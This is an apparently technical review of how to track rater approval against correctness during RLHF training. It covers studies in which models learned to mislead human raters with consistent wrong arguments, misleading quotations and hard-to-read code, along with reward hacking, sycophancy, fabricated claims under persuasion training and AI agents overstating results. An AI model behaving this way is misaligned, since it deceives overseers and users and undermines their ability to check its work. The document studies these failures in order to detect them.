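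The trained model also argued more consistently. In one case, the starting model explained at length why answer A was right and then defended B, and the rater noticed the contradiction. The trained model defended the same wrong answer throughout and convinced its rater. Some of its arguments quoted real passages from the story that did not support the conclusion, so even a rater who found the quotation could be misled.

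In programming, the trained model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code. One wrong program from the starting model passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests for its problem, but the rater found the fault because the code was clearly structured. The trained model's program for the same problem passed 26.8% of those tests. The rater could not follow the code and relied on tests instead, and the program passed every test the rater used.

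Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler possible explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the raters also wrote simple tests. This explanation doesn't require the model to have learned anything about people, but the result is still a problem for anyone who depends on such raters.

Raters were often confident in their mistakes. After the model was trained, they approved more wrong answers about stories with 100% confidence, while for wrong programs the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model in this experiment, so it could not have replaced the gold labels.

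### Stories cut to 482 tokens

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) began as a plan to extend the experiment using AI feedback instead of human feedback. The work started during Fluri's 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers posted their findings on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025. ICLR, the conference where the original paper appeared, published a version on April 27, 2026.

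They first reran the story task with the original code and the general reward model. As in the original, training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Wen's team had not known that the starting checkpoint it released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

One explanation is that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 could take 4,096. Chandna's team gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In 86 to 88% of cases it did not. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the others would be right about 57% of the time, so correctness could hardly have risen far above 50%, whatever the reward.

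The reward model received even less information. Its input contained the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. A table in the original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

Correctness rose when Wen and colleagues trained on the gold labels instead. If that run used the same shortened stories, they probably contained some information about the right answers. The policy had little chance of learning to use that information from a reward model that could not check the answers.

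The programming task had milder faults. A 384-token limit cut off the problem statement in roughly a third of cases. The policy's programs also had to fit into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, one of the things that misled raters. Chandna's team did not retrain the programming model, and would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect there.

### What happened after the repairs

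Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 couldn't process stories that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also asked the policy to reason before answering instead of afterward. They rewrote the reward model's instructions, telling it that marked quotations matched the story word for word and that it should not trust unmarked ones.

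With all these changes, training reward and accuracy rose together. To isolate the effect of the missing information, the researchers ran the new model and prompts with the old restrictions, so the policy again received shortened stories and the reward model received no story.

| | Shortened stories, none for the reward model | Full stories for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rises, accuracy goes from about 52% to 50% | Not run |
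| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stays close to guessing | Reward rises, accuracy goes from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row is good evidence that missing information kept correctness flat. With the same prompts, the same model was right almost three-quarters of the time when it had access to the stories, but was guessing without them.

The table does not support the researchers' stronger conclusion that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. They define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy. By that definition, it had already disappeared in the bottom left cell, where the information was still missing. Either the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, or the original fall in accuracy was partly chance. A drop from 52% to 50% on 250 questions would not be statistically significant.

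Their definition also leaves out cases like Run C, which matter most for checkpoint tracking. A policy that guesses and learns to argue well would produce the same pattern as Run C. The bottom left cell might be such a case, but human raters never judged its outputs.

The re-examination collected no human ratings. It retrained models in only one of the three set-ups, and the repairs changed the model and the prompts as well as the information. The researchers did not test these changes separately, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

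### The reply

Wen's team replied in the LessWrong post that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They described the experiment as a "model organism", an example of a problem deliberately constructed for study. They had not instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a flawed reward does not make the resulting behavior intentional, and the reward model differed enough from the human raters for the effect on raters to count as unintended.

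They argued that the shortened stories were realistic because popular training software often truncates inputs. They said leading laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies cannot. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The argument about hurried people has some merit, because a reward model trained on hurried raters' verdicts would learn to score arguments that it cannot fully check. But the raters had the story on the screen and could look for a quotation or read the passage around it, while the reward model could not. A fairer imitation of the raters would give the reward model a few excerpts, or let it search the story a limited number of times.

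The argument about truncation is weaker. Truncation is realistic in that developers do make this mistake, but a developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would fix it. The original paper also described its pipeline as standard and contrasted it with experiments that provoke bad behavior on purpose. Calling the pipeline a model organism afterward concedes part of the criticism, because readers who did not know the inputs had been shortened could not account for it.

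### What survives

Raters who did not know which model had written an output approved more wrong answers and wrong programs after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues give no reason to doubt these measurements, and faults in the training do not invalidate them. An evaluator who saw these figures at two checkpoints would have been right to worry about the later one.

The claim about the cause is much weaker on the story task. The policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and its reward did not depend on the story, so learning to sound right was almost the only way to improve its score. The experiment therefore cannot show how often a policy learns to mislead when it could also earn reward by reading carefully. The 24-point effect on the false-positive rate is not a reliable estimate for well-built training runs.

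The programming result holds up better. Most problem statements reached the policy intact, and a program could earn the reward by being correct. But two simple tests also rewarded incorrect programs, and human raters had a similar weakness. The setup is a plausible model of supervision by people who cannot check everything, although a hand-written rule provided the reward and no human judged programs during training. The experiment is worth repeating with longer limits and more raters.

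*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri helped supervise, distinguishes evidence that a model's behavior affects people from evidence about why the behavior occurs. It says that claims about misleading people usually need tests with people, and claims about causes need experiments that rule out other explanations, such as gaps in the model's knowledge. Wen and colleagues tested people but did not rule out the missing information as an explanation. Chandna's team tested that explanation, but only with automatic scores. Neither study settles whether training still misleads people when the model has that information, which a study using the repaired pipeline with human raters would answer.

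Both sides accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll describes training a model to earn thumbs-up ratings from users. Its reward rose, but in rare cases it behaved manipulatively. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that reviewers' scores for AI work can track real progress poorly, partly because runs in which the AI cheats and overstates its results accomplish less but look better. The reviewers who were fooled appear to be AIs, so this makes the general risk more plausible but doesn't show how often human raters would make the same mistake.

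### Checking what the policy and the reward source can see

A faulty pipeline is one possible cause when approval rises and correctness does not. If that is the cause, the divergence is still real and the outputs may still mislead people, but the remedy is to repair the inputs and train again rather than to stop early or collect better human comparisons.

Before training starts, the evaluator can check for missing information by printing the exact text that the policy and the reward source receive after the program applies every length limit. Chandna and colleagues checked the programming problems by adding a marker to the end of each one, running the code that shortens the text, and counting how often the marker disappeared.

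Truncation only matters if it removes something the policy needs. To find out, a strong model or a person can answer a sample of questions using only the text that reaches the policy, and then again using the full text. If a share $s$ of two-option questions is answerable and the policy has to guess at the rest, the highest correctness it can expect is

$$s + \frac{1 - s}{2} = \frac{1 + s}{2}.$$

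With $s$ at 13%, as in the story task, this gives the 57% mentioned earlier. An evaluator who had calculated this figure in advance would not have taken a flat correctness curve as evidence that the policy had learned to persuade rather than to be accurate.

The reward source needs its own test. The evaluator can write equally fluent arguments for the right and wrong answers to the same questions and compare their scores. If the right answer scores higher only about half the time, the reward carries almost no information about correctness. The evaluator can also attach the wrong story to each question. If the scores barely change, the reward hardly depends on the story. Both tests need repeating whenever developers replace the reward model or change a length limit.

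A short control run trained on gold labels helps locate the fault. If correctness rises in that run but not in the main one, the policy has at least some of the information it needs, and the reward is more likely to be the problem. If correctness stays flat in both, the policy may lack information or ability, or the training code may be broken.

### Looking for collapsed answers

Average correctness can hide a policy that always gives the same answer. If A and B are each right half of the time, a policy that always answers B scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The evaluator should record how often the policy gives each answer at every checkpoint, including the starting model. On the story task, this would have revealed the problem before reinforcement learning began.

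Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the policy answers B and $q$ the share on which B is right. Correctness can then be no higher than

$$\min(p, q) + \min(1 - p,\, 1 - q).$$

If B is the correct answer half the time, a policy that answers B on 98% of questions can be right on at most 52% of them. The released starting model, which answered B on 88.5% of questions, could have been right on at most 61.5%.

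Measuring correctness separately for questions where A is right and questions where B is right makes a collapse onto one letter obvious. A policy that answers B 98% of the time, regardless of the question, is right on 98% of the B questions and 2% of the A questions. The evaluator can also ask each question twice, with the options in opposite orders. A policy that relies on the content should choose the same option both times, so its letter should change.

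On an unbalanced test set, a policy that collapses to a single answer can appear to improve. If B is right on 54% of the questions, a policy that switches from always answering A to always answering B gains 8 points of correctness without learning anything. Making A the right answer on exactly half of the questions prevents this.

Programs and essays, which have no answer letters, can collapse in other ways. At each checkpoint, the evaluator can count outputs that are empty, stop at the length limit or are nearly identical to one another. Even in the repaired run, accuracy dipped during the first 75 steps because more responses reached the length limit before giving an answer.

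According to an appendix to the conference version, that run's accuracy rose from 36% to 70%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the starting figure probably means that many responses contained no usable answer. The policy could have gained the first 14 points just by learning to finish its responses, so only the 20 points above 50% are clear evidence that it got better at answering the questions.

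## Which patterns in the two curves count as a warning

Approval and correctness can each rise, hold steady or fall, and most combinations have both a worrying explanation and a harmless one. The table lists six patterns and, for each, the check that best tells the explanations apart.

| Pattern | Worrying cause | Harmless explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | The policy is learning to persuade as well as to answer | More outputs are right | Excess approval from incorrect outputs |
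| Approval rises, correctness is flat | Wrong answers have become more convincing | Better explanations of right answers, or more lenient raters | Which outputs gained approval; new ratings of the starting model's outputs |
| Correctness peaks and falls, approval climbs | The policy has dropped the task for a trick that works on raters | The gold labels reject a new answer format | Experts recheck approved outputs marked wrong |
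| Approval is steady, false-positive rate rises | Approvals of wrong answers make up for lost approvals of right ones | Only subtle errors are left | Share of all outputs that are wrong and approved |
| Correctness rises, raters get worse at checking | Outputs have become hard to follow | The policy is solving harder problems | Ratings on problems solved at both checkpoints |
| Both fall | The policy exploits a flaw in the reward that people can see | Outputs hit the length limit | Training reward; number of unfinished outputs |

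### Reading the six patterns

Two rising curves are usually a good sign, but the policy may be learning to persuade raters as well as learning the task, so excess approval is worth calculating even then. A few points of excess from incorrect outputs are weak evidence of persuasion, because mislabeled outputs or the disappearance of easy errors can also produce them. An excess that keeps growing on prompts the policy gets wrong at both checkpoints is stronger evidence.

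In Run C, approval rises while correctness stays flat. If the extra approvals went to correct outputs, the policy's explanations may just have improved. The evaluator can also mix the starting model's outputs into every session. If raters approve more of those than they used to, the raters have changed. Missing inputs can also keep correctness flat, as in Wen and colleagues' story task.

A more serious warning is correctness that peaks and then falls while approval keeps climbing, because the policy is getting worse and raters like it more. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this pattern with an AI evaluator in place of human raters. The evaluator answered questions about the policy's solutions, and the policy earned reward when the answers were favorable. Accuracy rose and leveled off, but when the researchers kept training far past that point, it dropped sharply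 while reward continued to rise. The policy had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions, and its reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the problem. Giving the evaluator the right answer on 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded small models directly for persuasion. The models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and an AI juror reported how likely it was to convict. With a skeptical juror, a 4-billion-parameter model raised that probability by an average of 0.49 initially and 0.86 after 100 training steps, close to the maximum of 0.9. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Although later checkpoints were more persuasive, their fabrications were easier for a model to recognize when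 it compared them with the evidence. An evaluator using story questions can check for fabrications with little effort by having a program search the passage for each quotation.

Steady approval is easy to ignore. In these two invented runs, raters approve 60% of outputs both at the start and at the end.

| | Start of both runs | End, policy worse | End, policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50% | 40% | 60% |
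| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Approval | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong and approved, share of all outputs | 15% | 24% | 15% |

In the run that went badly, raters approve wrong answers more often, which exactly offsets the approvals lost because fewer answers are right. In the other run, the policy solves harder problems, raters reject more of its correct solutions, and the remaining errors are subtler. The false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters approve) rises by a similar amount in both runs, but the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved rises only in the first.

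When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only right answers, correctness rose but raters got worse at checking solutions. Unreadable solutions matter little if a program can check the final answer, but if people have to check it, they are losing the ability to notice a later decline in correctness.

When approval and correctness both fall, raters are at least noticing that something is wrong. If training reward is still rising, the policy has probably found a flaw in the reward that doesn't fool people, as in Run B. If reward is falling too, the training process may be unstable. A sudden drop often has a more mundane cause, such as outputs that reach the length limit before giving an answer.

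### Signs that come before the loss

A falling correctness curve records damage that has already happened. An evaluator would prefer a sign that appears while the policy is still improving.

One possible warning sign is the share of outputs that are both wrong and approved. Correcting a wrong output raises its chance of approval by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. At the starting rates, raters approve 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so the gain is 60 points. If wrong answers become so convincing that raters approve 80% of them, the gain falls to 10 points. If the reward model makes the same mistakes as the raters, correct answers then earn little extra reward, and correctness might drift down because convincing wrong answers are easier to write. This prediction follows from the formula and the assumption about the reward model, and nobody appears to have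 tested it with human raters.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier sign. They trained models on programming tasks with exploitable automatic tests, then measured whether a model could judge if a program was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about cases where the two differed. These abilities emerged in stages before sustained reward hacking. A score based on probing for them predicted when hacking would begin and how severe it would become, even while the visible rate of hacking was low. But the abilities persisted when a correct reward suppressed the hacking, so a high score does not mean that the policy is currently hacking. Human raters are less predictable than a test suite, so a similar probe might not work for them.

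The starting model's hacking rate is a less reliable guide. *SimHack* found that a higher initial rate did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. A policy that seldom hacks at first may find an exploit during training and quickly come to use it more often. Several parts of the training recipe affect this process.

### How a known bias takes hold

The onset steps in the first section came from CHERRL, an environment that Wang and colleagues built to observe how a shortcut spreads. Training in CHERRL maximizes the score from an ordinary AI judge plus a 0.5 bonus, which a second AI judge adds when it detects a chosen feature.

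Onset requires two conditions at once. The average gap between scores with and without the bonus must reach a threshold, and the feature must be common among outputs that score at least 0.99 with the bonus. If the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of all outputs earned it. The second condition relies on fixed text patterns instead of a judge, so a single faulty detector is less likely to trigger both. Wang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature, and took the most common result as the onset. Neither condition requires the score without the bonus to fall, so onset can come before any loss of quality.

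To explain why onset came so much later in some runs than in others, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature among successful outputs}}{\text{odds of the feature among unsuccessful outputs}}.$$

An output counted as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5. If a feature appears in 20% of successful outputs and 32% of unsuccessful ones, its odds are 0.25 in the successful group and 0.47 in the unsuccessful group, which gives an odds ratio of 0.53.

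| Task | Favored feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Certain phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces whole outputs, so a feature that often accompanies good answers spreads with them, while a feature found mostly in bad answers is held back by their lower scores.

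Six runs is a small sample, and a perfect order in both tasks would occur by chance once in 36 times. The relationship is also weaker between tasks. Over the first 30 steps, the rigid format had a higher odds ratio than the favored health phrases (1.01 versus 0.78), but its onset came 210 steps later. The format may have been hard to produce, since the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

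The same general explanation fits the two settings without hacking. Training cannot reinforce what the policy hardly ever writes, and the policy rarely writes friendly closings in instruction-following tasks or rigid formats in medical answers. The researchers suspect that much longer runs would have produced hacking in these settings too.

This complicates tracking because the features that spread first tend to accompany good answers, so approval and correctness may both be rising at the time. An evaluator can prepare by searching the starting model's outputs for features that raters overrate, such as a confident tone, and calculating their odds ratios.

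The trained models also show that a preference score can be higher for a model that follows instructions less well. On IFBench, where a program checks whether the model followed its instructions, the model trained to praise itself scored 23.7, while one trained without an added bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the other 8.5.

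Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the onset of hacking from training logs, without seeing the unbiased score. The agent compared early and late outputs, guessed what the shortcut was, and narrowed down the step at which it became common. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its onset estimates were off by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those, although that estimate still fell within the range of plausible onsets. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps separately missed three of the six runs. A self-congratulatory closing sentence, for example, looks unremarkable on its own but is noticeable when nearly every late output has one.

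The agent worked on completed runs, so it could study the final outputs to learn what to search for, which it could not do during a live run. The test also left out the two settings without hacking, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate. In an exploratory trial, an agent built on another model looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of a run in which hacking began at step 116. It recognized the hacking but put the onset at step 631, the last checkpoint.

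### Do averages hide local failures?

A policy could improve on most prompts while learning to exploit the reward on a few. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, looked for such cases in stored results from models about the size of GPT-2, tiny by current standards. The data include 61 rows of checkpoint averages and 1,920 changes on individual prompts (64 prompts across 30 pairs of neighboring checkpoints). Abahana classified each change by whether the learned reward and an AI judge's score rose or fell.

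The most aggressive training had no KL penalty. It produced 256 changes on individual prompts, and both scores moved in 120 of them.

| Learned reward | Judge's score | Abahana's name for the class | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |

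The reward-hacking share was 37 of 256 (14.5%), the highest of any setting. In 3 of the 12 settings, the averages showed no reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. Abahana concludes that averages hide localized failures.

The counts do not establish this, because random changes would produce similar ones. If the four classes were equally likely, each would have 30 cases on average, and counts at least this uneven would occur about half the time. In nearly any setting, some prompts would land in the reward-hacking class regardless of how the averages changed.

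Abahana also reports that 38 of the 64 prompts fell into this class more than once. Scattering the 127 cases over the prompts at random would give about the same number. The most affected prompt had five cases, which is also no more than chance would produce, so these counts don't support Abahana's interpretation that failures concentrate on particular prompts.

Over all settings, reward and the judge's score moved in opposite directions 249 times and in the same direction 199 times, which is weak evidence of something beyond noise. But in almost half of the 249 cases (122), reward fell while the judge's score rose, so the reward model and the judge may simply have scored by somewhat different standards.

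An evaluator who wants to look for local failures can first measure the noise by drawing two sets of outputs from the same checkpoint and comparing them prompt by prompt. This shows how many cases land in each class when the policy has not changed, so only an excess over that number needs explaining. Ignoring tiny changes also helps. When Abahana required both scores to move by at least 0.2, the number of reward-hacking cases fell from 127 to 86 on individual prompts and from four to none in the checkpoint averages.

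Abahana then tried to predict the next reward-hacking cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint. The ROC-AUC was 0.821, meaning that a randomly chosen future case received a higher warning score than a randomly chosen non-case 82% of the time. Average precision, which summarizes the share of flagged items that are real cases as the threshold loosens, was only 0.256. Random guessing would score about 0.066, because 6.6% of the test items were real cases. At the threshold used, the model flagged about 180 of 576 changes, including 30 of the 38 real cases and about 150 false alarms.

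Even the ROC-AUC probably overstates what the model learned about training. Abahana split the changes at random, so the same prompts and runs appeared in both the training and test data. The reward-hacking class consists of changes in which the reward rises and the judge score falls. A high earlier judge score was the strongest predictor of this class, and a low earlier reward also raised the predicted risk. Regression to the mean would give the same result, since a score that is high partly by luck tends to fall next time and one that is low partly by bad luck tends to rise. A fairer test would hold out whole prompts and runs and score each output more than once to reduce the effect of luck.

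### Sycophancy across training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It can cause rater approval to diverge from correctness, because people often like to be agreed with.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2. The model already gave warmer feedback on work that the user liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. Both tendencies increased during reinforcement learning. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced the repeated mistakes, so the reward alone did not determine whether they increased or decreased.

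The same study found that people and the reward model usually preferred a helpful correction to a convincing answer that endorsed the user's misconception. But for the hardest misconceptions, the reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without access to fact-checking tools also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training will make this worse. They assume an idealized policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. For a prompt containing a false belief, let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that endorse it, and let $\beta$ be the strength of optimization. When $\beta$ is small,

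$$\Delta p \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where the two averages are the rewards for responses that endorse the belief and responses that correct it. If the starting model endorses it 20% of the time, agreeing earns 0.5 more reward on average, and $\beta$ is 1, the predicted increase is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 8 points. If the starting model endorses it only 1% of the time, the increase is half a point. Optimization amplifies what is already there. With strong optimization the approximation can fail, because a few responses with extremely high reward may outweigh the averages.

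Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These changes can cancel out. For example, if sycophancy rises by 15 points on 40% of the prompts and falls by 10 points on the rest, the average stays the same.

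The evaluator can measure which kind of answer the reward favors on each prompt before training, use that to divide the prompts into two groups, and then plot approval and correctness separately for each group. This is a better basis for local analysis than sorting changes after they occur.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (October 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. A claim in the prompt already influenced all the base models, which had only been through pretraining, and it influenced them more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, but every later checkpoint, starting with supervised fine-tuning, gave them up more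 often than its base model did.

Yao and colleagues also show why a falling rate of changed answers can mislead. They measure the lead in log-probability that a model's own answer has over the suggested one, and how much the suggestion reduces it. If a suggestion reduces every model's lead by 2, a base model with a lead of 1 changes its answer and a later checkpoint with a lead of 5 does not, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Later training typically multiplied the lead by 2 to 20, so models could seem less sycophantic just because they had become more confident in all their answers, including the wrong ones.

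*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) followed three open models through their main training stages with three sycophancy tests. Social sycophancy, such as validating a user who has behaved badly, generally rose most during supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3 went from 53% as a base model to 84% after this stage and 87% in its final form. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

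This is compatible with the theory of amplification. Preference training can only strengthen a habit in proportion to how often the model already shows it, and supervised fine-tuning may have produced most of the habit. The study cannot fully rule out human preferences as a cause, because other models that had been through preference training generated part of the supervised data. Its measurements also come from AI judges, and neither study of open models measured whether people approved of the outputs.

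### Where the baseline checkpoint should lie

The choice of baseline can reverse the apparent effect of training. One of Yang and colleagues' tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The final version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, did so 42.6% of the time. Training appears to have either raised or lowered that rate, depending on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison.

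| Baseline | Rate at baseline | Change by the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.9% | −23.3 points |
| After mid-training | 24.5% | +18.1 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 53.4% | −10.8 points |
| After preference training | 48.0% | −5.4 points |

Mid-training is further training on a smaller set of better text. The final model is much more sycophantic when compared with the mid-training row, but less so when compared with any other row.

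Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning requires a baseline from the exact checkpoint where it began, because an earlier baseline would also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning. If a run has several stages of reinforcement learning, each needs its own baseline. For example, Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points in preference training and by 11.7 points in the later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where one might not expect it.

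But that baseline misses any increase in approval of wrong answers that happened before reinforcement learning. Suppose that raters approve 15% of a base model's wrong answers, 30% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added only 2 points, so excess approval measured from its start would be close to zero, even though raters now approve more than twice the share of wrong answers that they approved for the base model. Supervised fine-tuning could plausibly have this effect, since it teaches a model to imitate fluent, well-organized answers whether or not the model has the knowledge to answer correctly.

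The evaluator should therefore include at least one checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning and report the false-positive rate as well as the excess. Base models can be awkward to test. Yang and colleagues had to filter out incoherent responses, and Yao and colleagues excluded one base model from the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter. Raters will reject malformed answers for reasons unrelated to persuasion, which makes the early false-positive rate look too low. If many answers are malformed, the evaluator can make a fairer comparison by using an early supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, taken once the model has learned the answer format.

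## Setting an alarm and deciding when to stop training

Evaluators should write the alarm rule before training starts, because if they decide what counts as a warning after seeing the curves, someone can usually find a reason to let the run continue. The rule should state which quantity to watch, what threshold sets off the alarm, how many times the evaluator will check, and what happens if it goes off.

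The share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved is a sensible quantity to set an alarm on. It starts at 15% in Runs A, B and C. Excess approval reacts sooner when correctness is also rising, but unlike that share, it can rise just because easy errors disappear.

When setting an alarm, the easiest part to leave out is what to do when it goes off. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It also seems to have had no rule for what to do if expert testers had doubts but user data was favorable, so it had to decide after seeing that data.

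After launching the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and restoring the previous version then took about 24 hours. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An alarm therefore has to test the model with all the changes combined, as well as each change separately.

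Afterward, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. A rule for checkpoints can include the same provision, so that high approval never overrides a warning from another source.

### Two declines in a row

A popular rule is to stop when a score falls at two successive checkpoints. It is easy to explain and needs no estimate of the noise, but it often gives false alarms when nothing is changing.

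If true correctness is flat and each measurement has independent noise, any order of the measured scores is equally likely. Three scores can come in six orders, only one of which is a steady decline, so the chance of two drops in a row is 1 in 6.

Five scores can come in 120 orders. Two declines in a row can start at the first, second or third score, and each case covers 20 orders, for a total of 60. Five orders decline throughout the first four scores and five throughout the last four, so these are counted more than once. Counting each order only once leaves 50, so the chance of a false alarm is 50 in 120, or about 42%.

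Ten scores can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. OEIS's *A049774*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 822,041 orders without two declines in a row. The other 77% would set off the alarm.

More ratings per checkpoint would make the random ups and downs smaller but would not reduce false alarms, because the rule treats a fall of a tenth of a point the same as a fall of ten points. Requiring three declines in a row lowers the chance of a false alarm to 7.5% for five checkpoints and, by the count in OEIS's *A117158*, to 23% for ten. It also delays the alarm in a run that really is getting worse.

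The alarm can also require two signals at once, as Wang and colleagues' definition of onset does. If approval must rise twice while correctness falls twice, and the noise in the two curves is independent, the chance of a false alarm in ten checkpoints is about 20%.

### Why EvalStop had so few false alarms

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report much better results for the two-decline rule, which they designed for computing clusters that many customers share. When a job's evaluation score falls twice in a row, the system stops the job, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint. In the main test, 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were cases of reward hacking. It caught 99.3% of such cases, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

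These results come from a simulator, not from real training. In about 60% of the reinforcement-learning runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30 points. In the others, it kept improving until the end, apart from noise.

That assumption explains most of the difference from the flat-curve figures. If the true score rises by one standard error (the typical size of the noise) from each checkpoint to the next, the chance that any given three consecutive scores fall twice in a row is about 1.6%, compared with 16.7% on a flat curve. The chance of a false alarm over six checkpoints is about 6%, compared with 52%. Real runs often level off without any hacking, and then the flat-curve figures apply.

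The declines in the simulator were also large compared with the noise. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.12, the false-positive rate rose from 0 to 14% and the share of hacking runs caught fell from 100% to 70%. They warn that noise carrying over from one checkpoint to the next would probably cause more false alarms.

The two-decline rule's 1.5% false-positive rate seems to include jobs that had little chance of a false alarm. A comparison rule stopped every reinforcement-learning run at a fixed point, so it must have stopped all the healthy ones, but its reported false-positive rate is only 64.5%. That rate would make sense if the calculation also counted about 40 jobs of other types. In that case, the two-decline rule wrongly stopped about 2.3% of healthy reinforcement-learning runs, which is still low.

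The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common hacking is. In the simulator, it fell to 89% when only a fifth of the runs involved hacking. It would be far lower if the healthy runs were flat. If a fifth of runs involve hacking and the rule catches all of them but also stops 42% of the healthy runs, only about three in eight alarms are real.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the system evaluated each run. The table shows the share of planned computing time that early stopping saved and the chance of a false alarm on a flat curve with the same number of evaluations.

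| Evaluation after every | Evaluations per run | Computing time saved in the simulator | False alarm on a flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of training | 20 | 24.1% | 97% |
| 10% | 10 | 14.8% | 77% |
| 15% | 6 | 9.9% | 52% |
| 20% | 5 | 4.8% | 42% |
| 30% | 3 | 0.7% | 17% |

Frequent evaluation saves more because detecting two declines takes at least two evaluations after the peak. With an evaluation after every 30% of training, there is rarely time for both. But a healthy run improves less between closely spaced evaluations, so noise can more easily make its score appear to fall. The paper doesn't give false-positive rates for the different frequencies, so some of the 24.1% may come from stopping healthy runs.

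### Rules that use the size of the change

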